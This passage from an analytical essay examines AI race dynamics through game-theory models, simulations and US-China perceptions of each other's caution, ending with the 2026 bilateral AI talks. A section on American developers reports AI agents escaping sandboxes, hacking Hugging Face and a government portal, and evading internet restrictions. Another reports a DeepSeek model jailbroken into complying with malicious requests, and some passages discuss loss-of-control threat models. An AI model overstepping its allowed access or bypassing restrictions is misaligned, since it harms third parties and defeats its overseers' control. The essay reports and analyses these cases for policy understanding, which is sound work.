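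Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and four years later invaded Egypt with France and Israel, despite American opposition and great risk to its currency. Moscow responded with veiled threats of missile attack, and Britain gave up within days under American financial pressure. Historians often call the Suez operation reckless, but hardly anyone cites it as evidence that new nuclear powers are reckless. If Pakistan or China had launched a similar invasion four years after its first test, that invasion would probably be a standard example.

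## How does a wrong belief about a rival's caution change an AI race?

A wrong belief about a rival's caution can start an AI race in some models and makes no difference in others. Researchers have studied the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, mostly with game theory and simulations because it is still under way. Forecasts about new nuclear powers, by contrast, can be compared with what those powers went on to do.

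### When the belief decides the outcome

Suppose two states each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. The table shows what a state gets on average, after allowing for the chance of an accident.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 4 | 1 |
| State rushes | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Let p be the probability a state assigns to its rival rushing. The state's expected payoff is 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p from care and 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p from rushing, so care is better when p is below one half. A state that puts p at 0.3 expects 3.1 from care and 2.7 from rushing. If it wrongly raises p to 0.6, it expects 2.2 from care and 2.4 from rushing, so it rushes. If both states make this mistake, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have received had both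 taken care.

A state also loses if it makes the opposite mistake and trusts its rival too much. If it puts p at 0.3 when the rival is certain to rush, it will be careful and get 1 instead of 2. The rival benefits from this mistake, getting 3 instead of 2, whereas mutual suspicion hurts both states.

If the reward for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, rushing is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p, which is always one more than being careful is worth. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. A state will rush even if it is sure that its rival will be careful, so correcting its belief about the rival would not change its choice.

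Even in the assurance game, p measures more than the rival's recklessness. Suppose a state sees a chance r that its rival is reckless and will rush whatever happens, and a chance s that a rival who isn't reckless will rush out of fear. Then

p = r + (1 − r)s.

With s at 0.2, raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 raises p from 0.28 to 0.6 and makes rushing the better choice. If r stays at 0.1 but s rises to 0.5, p is 0.55 and the state should also rush. So a state can judge its rival's character correctly and still rush because the rival has misjudged the state.

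A risk-averse rival won't necessarily be careful, either. Being careful is the riskier choice in the table, because it yields 4 or 1 while rushing yields 3 or 2. A state that fears being left behind enough to value that outcome at 0 instead of 1 will be careful only while p is below one third. A state that fears accidents more than defeat would be more inclined to be careful. To predict what a risk-averse rival will do, an observer has to know which danger it fears more.

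### How large the reward for rushing has to be

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, ties such payoffs to features of the race. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and great-power war.

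A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is what the paper calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game above. So despite the title, the model itself leaves open which game the United States and China are in.

In the second case, a little algebra shows that holding back is better while

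p < 1 − g/c.

Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second and x is 0.3, so that g is 20.

| Shared cost c | Hold back if the chance that the rival accelerates is |
|---|---|
| 15 | (never) |
| 25 | below 20% |
| 40 | below 50% |
| 200 | below 90% |

Beliefs about the rival matter most in the middle of this range. When the shared cost is 15, even a trusting country accelerates, and when it is 200, even a fairly suspicious one should hold back. These thresholds assume that a second accelerating country adds no further danger. If it did, holding back would make sense at higher values of p.

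The model also assumes that both countries see the same costs and benefits. Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions to future work, but they could matter a lot. Suppose each country puts the shared cost at 200 and thinks the other puts it at 15. Each then expects the other to accelerate whatever happens, so both accelerate. Each country underestimates the risk the other perceives, even though neither has misjudged the danger itself or the other's risk tolerance. This is the perceptual dilemma that Plous described.

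In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn returns from lesser AI until it does. Restraint can then survive even if g is larger than c, provided that AGI is probably far off and mutual restraint yields higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. Countries can sustain it by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Abraham and colleagues point out that such punishments work only if countries can detect cheating. If each round also carried a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which one country wrongly thought the other had cheated, the arrangement would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 rounds.

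### Trading safety for speed

Other models let competitors choose how careful to be, not just whether to rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a random capability between 0 and μ, and each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own safety level.

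When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so cutting corners gains little and teams are safer. Enmity makes disaster more likely, and so, in most cases, do additional teams. The effect of information is more surprising. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give for two teams when μ is 1:

| Whose capability a team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
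|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest here, partly because teams that know they are neck and neck cut safety to get ahead.

This conclusion partly depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow for luck. The higher-scoring of two states wins with probability

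1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. But unless the race is highly decisive, states are safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each knows only its own, because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

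In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race that unfolds over time. In each period, two states decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is close enough to have a chance of winning will cut corners on safety, so the shared danger can fall when that state catches up. An observer might take such a state to be reckless by nature, though its behaviour would change with its position in the race. The leader may also deploy a risky technology early to stop its rival from doing something riskier, and a leader that overestimated the rival's recklessness would presumably do this too often.

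Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can also backfire. Suppose a state rejects a powerful system with a 20% chance of disaster and deploys a weaker one with a 2% chance. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 10%, the state may switch to it, raising the chance of disaster from 2% to 10%. The research reduces the total danger only once it brings the powerful system's risk below 2%.

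### What if a player is wrong about the other's caution?

None of these three models, at least in its basic form, lets a player be wrong about its rival's risk tolerance. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, competitors may not know each other's capability, but they all weigh a disaster the same way. Stafford and colleagues vary the states' knowledge, their enmity and the trade-off between safety and performance. Enmity measures how much a state minds losing to its rival, so it is part of the stakes rather than a measure of recklessness.

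Emery-Xu and colleagues separate their work from research on states that are too pessimistic about a rival's intentions. They quote Albert Einstein, who had misjudged Germany's progress rather than its caution, as saying that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

The effect of an error about caution can be calculated in the simplest case of the Armstrong model, with two teams, full enmity, μ at 1 and no information about capability. A team in this case gains only if it wins and its AI works, so it picks the s that maximises s times its chance of winning. In equilibrium both teams choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

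- If each team wrongly expects the other to choose 0.2, each does best by choosing 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.
- If each wrongly expects the other to choose 0.8, each chooses about 0.69, and the chance falls to 31%.
- If only one team is this trusting and the other stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 44%, but the trusting team's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 33%.

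In this case, underrating a rival's recklessness makes everyone safer but puts the trusting side at a disadvantage. A government that cares mainly about not losing would have good reason to avoid that mistake, even though overrating the rival's recklessness is worse for the world. The result may not hold in models where a reckless winner could do further harm with its AI.

### A race that defeats itself

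Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Advocates of an American race to build it usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and reason that they make racing extremely dangerous:

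1. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself.
2. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. A system that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control.
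3. Whoever controlled the system at home could overpower the rest of the country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or assurance game. However, one of their examples shows how a belief about the rival can still justify racing. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If the real chance of China building it was only 5%, the United States has doubled the danger it faces, from 5% to 10%, because it exaggerated the threat from China.

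In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. A state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race, so it would need to be very wrong about the rival before the error mattered. But this threshold depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race. If being left behind is worth −40, the threshold falls to about 16%.

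Someone who fears a rival with a decisive military advantage might well choose the second figure. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race may itself end in war or loss of control, so mutual racing should have a very low value too. If mutual racing were worth −39, the gap would again be only one point and the threshold would return to about 89%. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether racing makes the worst outcomes less likely or only changes who causes them.

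Their case for cooperation also depends on governments being rational and well informed. They suggest that states could build trust partly by showing each other that they are rational. If so, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is irrational or unaware of the danger will see a reason to race that the rival's actual preferences do not justify.

### Simulated races

People in simulations can make mistakes that formal models rule out. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. If China had then invaded, the players might have seen the invasion as proof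 of Chinese recklessness, even though the American team had changed China's stakes. Katzke and Futerman cite another report on war games in which states that were falling behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

RAND has run exercises in which participants advise a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This suggests that people can disagree about racing because they expect different rewards, even if they agree about the rival.

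These exercises are better at showing how a mistake could happen than how likely it is. The moderator decides how the odds of an invasion change, so the result partly reflects the designers' own view of China. Players also risk nothing if they guess wrong.

### Which game fits AI?

As with nuclear weapons, the existence of a race does not show which game the players are in, so evidence about the size and duration of a lead is more useful. If a follower can copy or steal a new system within months, being first is worth less, which favours the assurance game. But a lead could also grow. In a RAND economic model, better technology leads to wider use, which in turn improves the technology and pays for more infrastructure.

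Military experts disagree about how much a country would gain by leading the AI race. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the winner would gain less than advocates of racing claim, and a rival should be less likely to attack out of desperation. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is impossible.

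The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competing companies already cut corners on safety. A fast race might well reduce uncertainty about what a rival has built, but it would leave less time to learn how much risk the rival will accept.

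The most direct test of a player's preferences is to see how it responds to restraint, as Plous did in his experiment. With real states, the test works only if the state could go faster and is convinced that its rival has slowed down. If it slows because it has run out of chips, we learn nothing about its preferences.

The answer probably also depends on the AI system. A prisoner's dilemma seems to fit better when a new system offers a useful lead and an accident would do limited shared harm. An assurance game becomes more plausible once governments believe a system could escape control or start a war. Similarly, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

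Two governments may also be playing different games. If one puts the shared cost in the RAND example at 200 and the other at 15, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first is right to expect this. Reassuring the second government would not help, because it isn't racing out of fear. Convincing evidence of the danger might help, because a government that raised its estimate from 15 to 200 would then prefer mutual restraint.

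## Do the United States and China misjudge each other's caution in developing AI?

In the RAND game, a country that expects its rival to speed up whatever happens should speed up too. What Washington and Beijing assume about each other could therefore decide how they develop AI. American statements about China tend to run three claims together:

- China is racing, meaning that its government is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first.
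- China would not slow down if the United States did.
- China is less careful, meaning that its developers would accept a worse chance of disaster for the same gain.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A government could race very carefully, and companies with no interest in AGI could release badly protected models. A country that raced only out of fear would slow down if its rival did. The first claim is mostly about what Beijing thinks is at stake. Only the third is about risk tolerance, and even developers who look careless may simply think an accident is unlikely.

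### What Americans claim

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later became an under secretary of state, told Reuters at the time that China was racing towards AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

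*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as stressing the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and slow rivals. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

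Most of these statements are about who will win. Some also imply that China would not slow down, because warning that regulation would hand victory to China means assuming that China would not regulate too. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, came close to saying so in January 2025, when he complained that President Biden had hamstrung American companies with his order on AI without asking whether China would restrict its own.

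Hardly any of them address whether China is less careful. Bessent was complaining about attacks on computers, which are weak evidence of how Chinese developers weigh the risk of losing control of a system.

American officials also disagree about what the race is for. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks said winning meant having the world run on American technology. A government that mainly wants to sell chips and software has much less reason to risk building an uncontrollable system, because it could tolerate coming second in sales.

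### Where the race story came from

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. One of the co-authors set out its argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

The article traces American fears to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

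Defence contractors made a similar argument. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company that won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior Biden officials increasingly worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would permanently dominate the others. They had already restricted China's access to advanced chips.

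Under Trump, companies have used the same story about China to argue for less regulation. OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests had already warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Companies with opposite interests also invoke competition with China. Anthropic cites it as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. If a lobbyist would warn of a Chinese race whether or not there was one, the warning is almost no evidence of one. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China is racing at 30% and thinks a company would issue the warning 95% of the time if China were racing and 90% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the estimate only to about 31%.

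But a self-interested claim can still be true, and Transformer accepts that some of the people making it are sincere. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and narrow interests exaggerated foreign threats. This comparison is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it does not show what Beijing is doing.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

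China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, Transformer reports. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with the country's demographic problems. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions general AI, but only with a pledge to "explore development paths" towards it.

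Published plans are weak evidence against a secret project, since an American plan published in 1942 would not have mentioned the Manhattan Project. Stronger evidence is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control. A state-led attempt to build AGI in the American style would need such control, which would be much harder to hide. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models for anyone to download, which would be odd if they expected the next version to give China military dominance.

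Chinese executives are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Language may explain part of the difference, since the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", and several prominent Chinese scientists think real AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But translation can't explain why Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the eventual goal was superintelligence.

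Transformer argues that China's spending on AI does not match its ambition. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison understates China's commitment, because Zhipu is a fairly small company. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years, though American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

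The gap in spending may be due more to China's limited resources than to its preferences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so putting everything into computing power would make little sense for them. Their behaviour might change if the United States stopped restricting their access to chips.

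China's response to the chips it can buy is slightly better evidence. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips that Nvidia may sell there, because it was trying to build its own. A government desperate to reach AGI within two or three years would presumably take every chip it could get. But China might be buying few because it fears depending on an American supplier, and still want AGI very much. The US government is also investigating alleged smuggling of better chips to China.

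The claim that the Chinese state is sprinting towards AGI has little support. There is much better evidence that some large Chinese companies want to build it and that the state wants them to compete. An American official who believes the claim probably overestimates how much Beijing thinks it would gain by being first.

### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Chinese leaders have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. Andrew Yao, China's best-known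 computer scientist, joined Western researchers in Beijing in 2024 to call for limits on systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval. These statements suggest that prominent people in China see a risk, but they don't show how much risk those people would accept.

China's binding rules are better evidence. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national regulations, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The United States has no comparable federal requirement. However, the Chinese rules focus on politically sensitive content and exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they could fail to cover a dangerous laboratory experiment. They do show that Beijing will slow down a product to protect something it values, in this case political control.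 This weakens the claim that China would never trade speed for safety, unless there is a reason it would make that exception only for censorship.

Independent ratings favour the leading American companies. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu received a D and Alibaba a D−. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, also received a D. The index relies partly on what companies publish about themselves. The institute noted in an earlier edition that such disclosure is less customary in China, where companies depend less on voluntary safety policies because the state already regulates them.

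Tests of the models themselves found a bigger difference. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The department also promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in the result, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

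Even a 94% failure rate doesn't show that DeepSeek accepts more danger, because the danger also depends on what a model can do. Suppose a more capable American model could do 20 times as much damage when someone misuses it. If each unit of damage by the weaker model counts as 1, the expected damage from a malicious request is

0.94 × 1 = 0.94 for the weaker model, and 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 for the stronger one.

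A developer that is behind can be less careful than the leader and still run less risk. It may also think that strong safeguards are pointless in a model that anyone can download and modify, or it may have spent its limited money on other things. These explanations become less reassuring as Chinese models improve, because developers could keep using weak safeguards out of habit after the original reasons no longer apply.

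### American developers by the same yardsticks

The most serious public incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

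OpenAI then slowed down. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest planned training run of that kind on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then announced a much broader pause, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

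Someone in Beijing could read this record in two ways. OpenAI gave up time and revenue when it saw a danger, which suggests it is not indifferent to risk. But it paused after its agents had attacked another company, restarted within weeks, and another failure followed. Its leaders may have overestimated their new safeguards, or they may have known the safeguards were weak and gone ahead because competitors were close behind. How people act once they know about a danger is better evidence of their risk tolerance than the accident itself, as with Soviet officials after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Only internal records from late August could show how much risk OpenAI's leaders thought remained.

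Correspondence bias, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances, is an obvious risk when the two countries judge each other's caution. For example, an American might blame OpenAI's break-in on a badly isolated test but DeepSeek's weak safeguards on Chinese indifference to safety.

The public record is also lopsided. Americans know about these incidents partly because OpenAI published a report and let outsiders investigate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese developer had a similar accident in 2026, and that only one in ten such accidents would become public. Hearing of none should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 47%.

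The table sorts the main evidence from both countries by what it is best at revealing.

| Evidence | Mostly bears on | Why it doesn't settle risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| China's plans say little about AGI | Stakes | Beijing may doubt that AGI is near |
| Chinese companies spend less | Stakes | Chip limits may leave them no choice |
| Xi's statements on human control | Perceived risk | Words cost nothing |
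| Chinese rules on public AI services | Stakes | The rules mainly protect political control |
| Weak safeguards in a DeepSeek model | Perceived risk | The developer may have thought the model harmless |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Perceived risk | OpenAI may have trusted its isolation measures |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | Perceived risk | They followed failures that changed its estimate |

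None of the evidence isolates risk tolerance, so nobody has shown that developers in either country would accept worse odds than those in the other if both saw the same danger and had the same amount to gain.

### Will Chinese restraint last?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had created and promoted almost all of the narrative of a race. Their claim covers only what China says and does in public, and they warn that Beijing may feel forced to race if Washington keeps insisting that a race is under way.

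Sceptics can reply that China gives up little by holding back, because it is behind and short of chips, and that a country in second place benefits from any agreement that slows the leader. If this is right, Chinese calls for caution are no evidence of how China would behave if it were ahead. This is a good point, but it applies equally to American companies that call for restrictions on Chinese chips in the name of safety.

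The second reply is that China isn't racing yet but will start. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI. He wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could give up some of it to work on safety at the critical moment.

This second reply exposes a weakness in the reassuring view. If Beijing is holding back because it thinks superintelligence is science fiction, its restraint comes from seeing little at stake rather than from caution. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence may also underestimate the danger of losing control of it. Such a government could change course quickly after one impressive demonstration.

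But waking up to AGI could mean noticing its dangers as well as its benefits. In January 2025, for example, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. He may still want America to win, but he now describes a danger that a faster race could make worse.

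Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. They point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that a leading company will delay its work for safety, though OpenAI paused for its own reasons and while its American competitors were still working.

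The forecast matters more than the present state of affairs for decisions that take years. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 15% chance that China is racing now, and a 40% chance that it will start within three years if it isn't. The chance of a Chinese race by then is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 49%.

The analyst can reject the claim that China is racing and still prepare for a race. But if a crash American programme would raise the 40% estimate to 70%, the total would rise to about 75%, and the programme would account for about a third of that total. Analysts who appear to disagree about what China is doing now may in fact disagree about these two conditional forecasts, for which there is far less evidence.

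The claim that China would not slow down if the United States did is also untested. OpenAI's pauses involved one company, and most lasted weeks. Chinese developers had no way to verify them, and American competitors carried on. Even if every Chinese company had continued at full speed during the pauses, that would not show how Beijing would respond to a national slowdown it could verify.

### How China sees American caution

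Some evidence suggests that American policy affects Chinese arguments about safety. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, and the speaker may have had reasons to blame Washington, but it is consistent with the view that some Chinese officials would favour restraint as long as they thought the United States might share it.

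The best measurements concern military moves rather than AI. They come from the 2016 survey in which the Chinese public judged American intentions more harshly than the American public judged Chinese intentions. According to Abbe, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues gave respondents conflict scenarios set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Each public thought its own side was acting defensively and the other aggressively.

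The two publics also responded differently when the researchers first asked them to consider the other side's perspective. Americans became more willing to answer a Chinese step back with one of their own. Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate after an American step back, because they took it as a sign of weakness. If Chinese officials think the same way, they might see OpenAI's pauses as proof that American companies are in trouble and as a good time to catch up.

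How ordinary citizens responded in 2016 is a doubtful guide to Chinese AI policy ten years later. The difference between the countries may also have shrunk. Abbe thinks Americans may now respond more like the Chinese did, and cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of Americans who called China an enemy reached 42% in 2024. By 2026 American opinion had softened a little, but 71% still had an unfavourable view of China.

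An earlier experiment in Abbe's review found the American half of what Plous called a perceptual dilemma. American adults said they wanted both sides to reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer that only China escalate. The researchers did not measure what Chinese citizens wanted, so the experiment cannot show whether the Americans were wrong.

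Chinese analysts who take a harsh view of the United States have good reason to think that Washington wants to win in AI, since the president says so and American chip controls are a real attempt to hold China back. The evidence is mixed on whether Americans would accept almost any danger in order to win. Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed any "globalist regulation", but he also said that people had to watch it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In the November midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed unrestricted building of data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

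Washington is also less single-minded about chips than it looks from Beijing. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has let Nvidia sell H200s to China under certain conditions, which a government would not do if it thought second place meant defeat. A Chinese analyst who treats the Action Plan as the whole of American policy makes much the same mistake as an American who takes Eddie Wu's ambitions for those of the Chinese state.

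### The 2026 dialogue

The two governments began formal talks on AI in September 2026. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first exchange in the United States, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan's UDN. It took place alongside trade negotiations. The official Chinese description, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called those consultations candid, in-depth and constructive.

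Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still used "artificial intelligence" in its account, so the claimed change in wording is poor evidence that Beijing has adopted American ideas about superintelligence.

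Bessent said in early November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, each will learn something about which dangers the other takes seriously. But on 16 November, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Within about a week, Chinese officials therefore saw the United States offer to cooperate on safety and try again to slow China down.

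Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement included this. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

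Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump feels free to approve the talks because he is confident the United States is ahead. Chan's explanation fits the models in which a comfortable lead reduces the pressure to cut corners, and it suggests that American interest in guardrails could fade if Chinese AI caught up. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

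The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Its most practical task is to make the incident channel work. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if runaway AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into other websites. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, said much would depend on who answered the calls and what counted as an incident. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash could all qualify, and the September announcements did not settle which would.

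## Are authoritarian states readier to hand military decisions to machines?

The United States and China also have to guess how far each other's armed forces will let machines make decisions in war. American officials have often assumed that dictatorships will go further than democracies. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, gave the best-known version of this claim in a speech on 14 December 2015. He argued that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and do not trust them, so they will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", though he called this a hypothesis (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*).

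Work's main evidence was a Soviet plan for a "reconnaissance strike complex", a network linking sensors to precision weapons, which he said was going to be completely automated. He also quoted a forecast by Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's General Staff, that Russia might soon create a robotic unit able to fight independently. Work made similar forecasts about his own side, saying that if the first thing through a breach in ten years was not an unmanned system, "shame on us".

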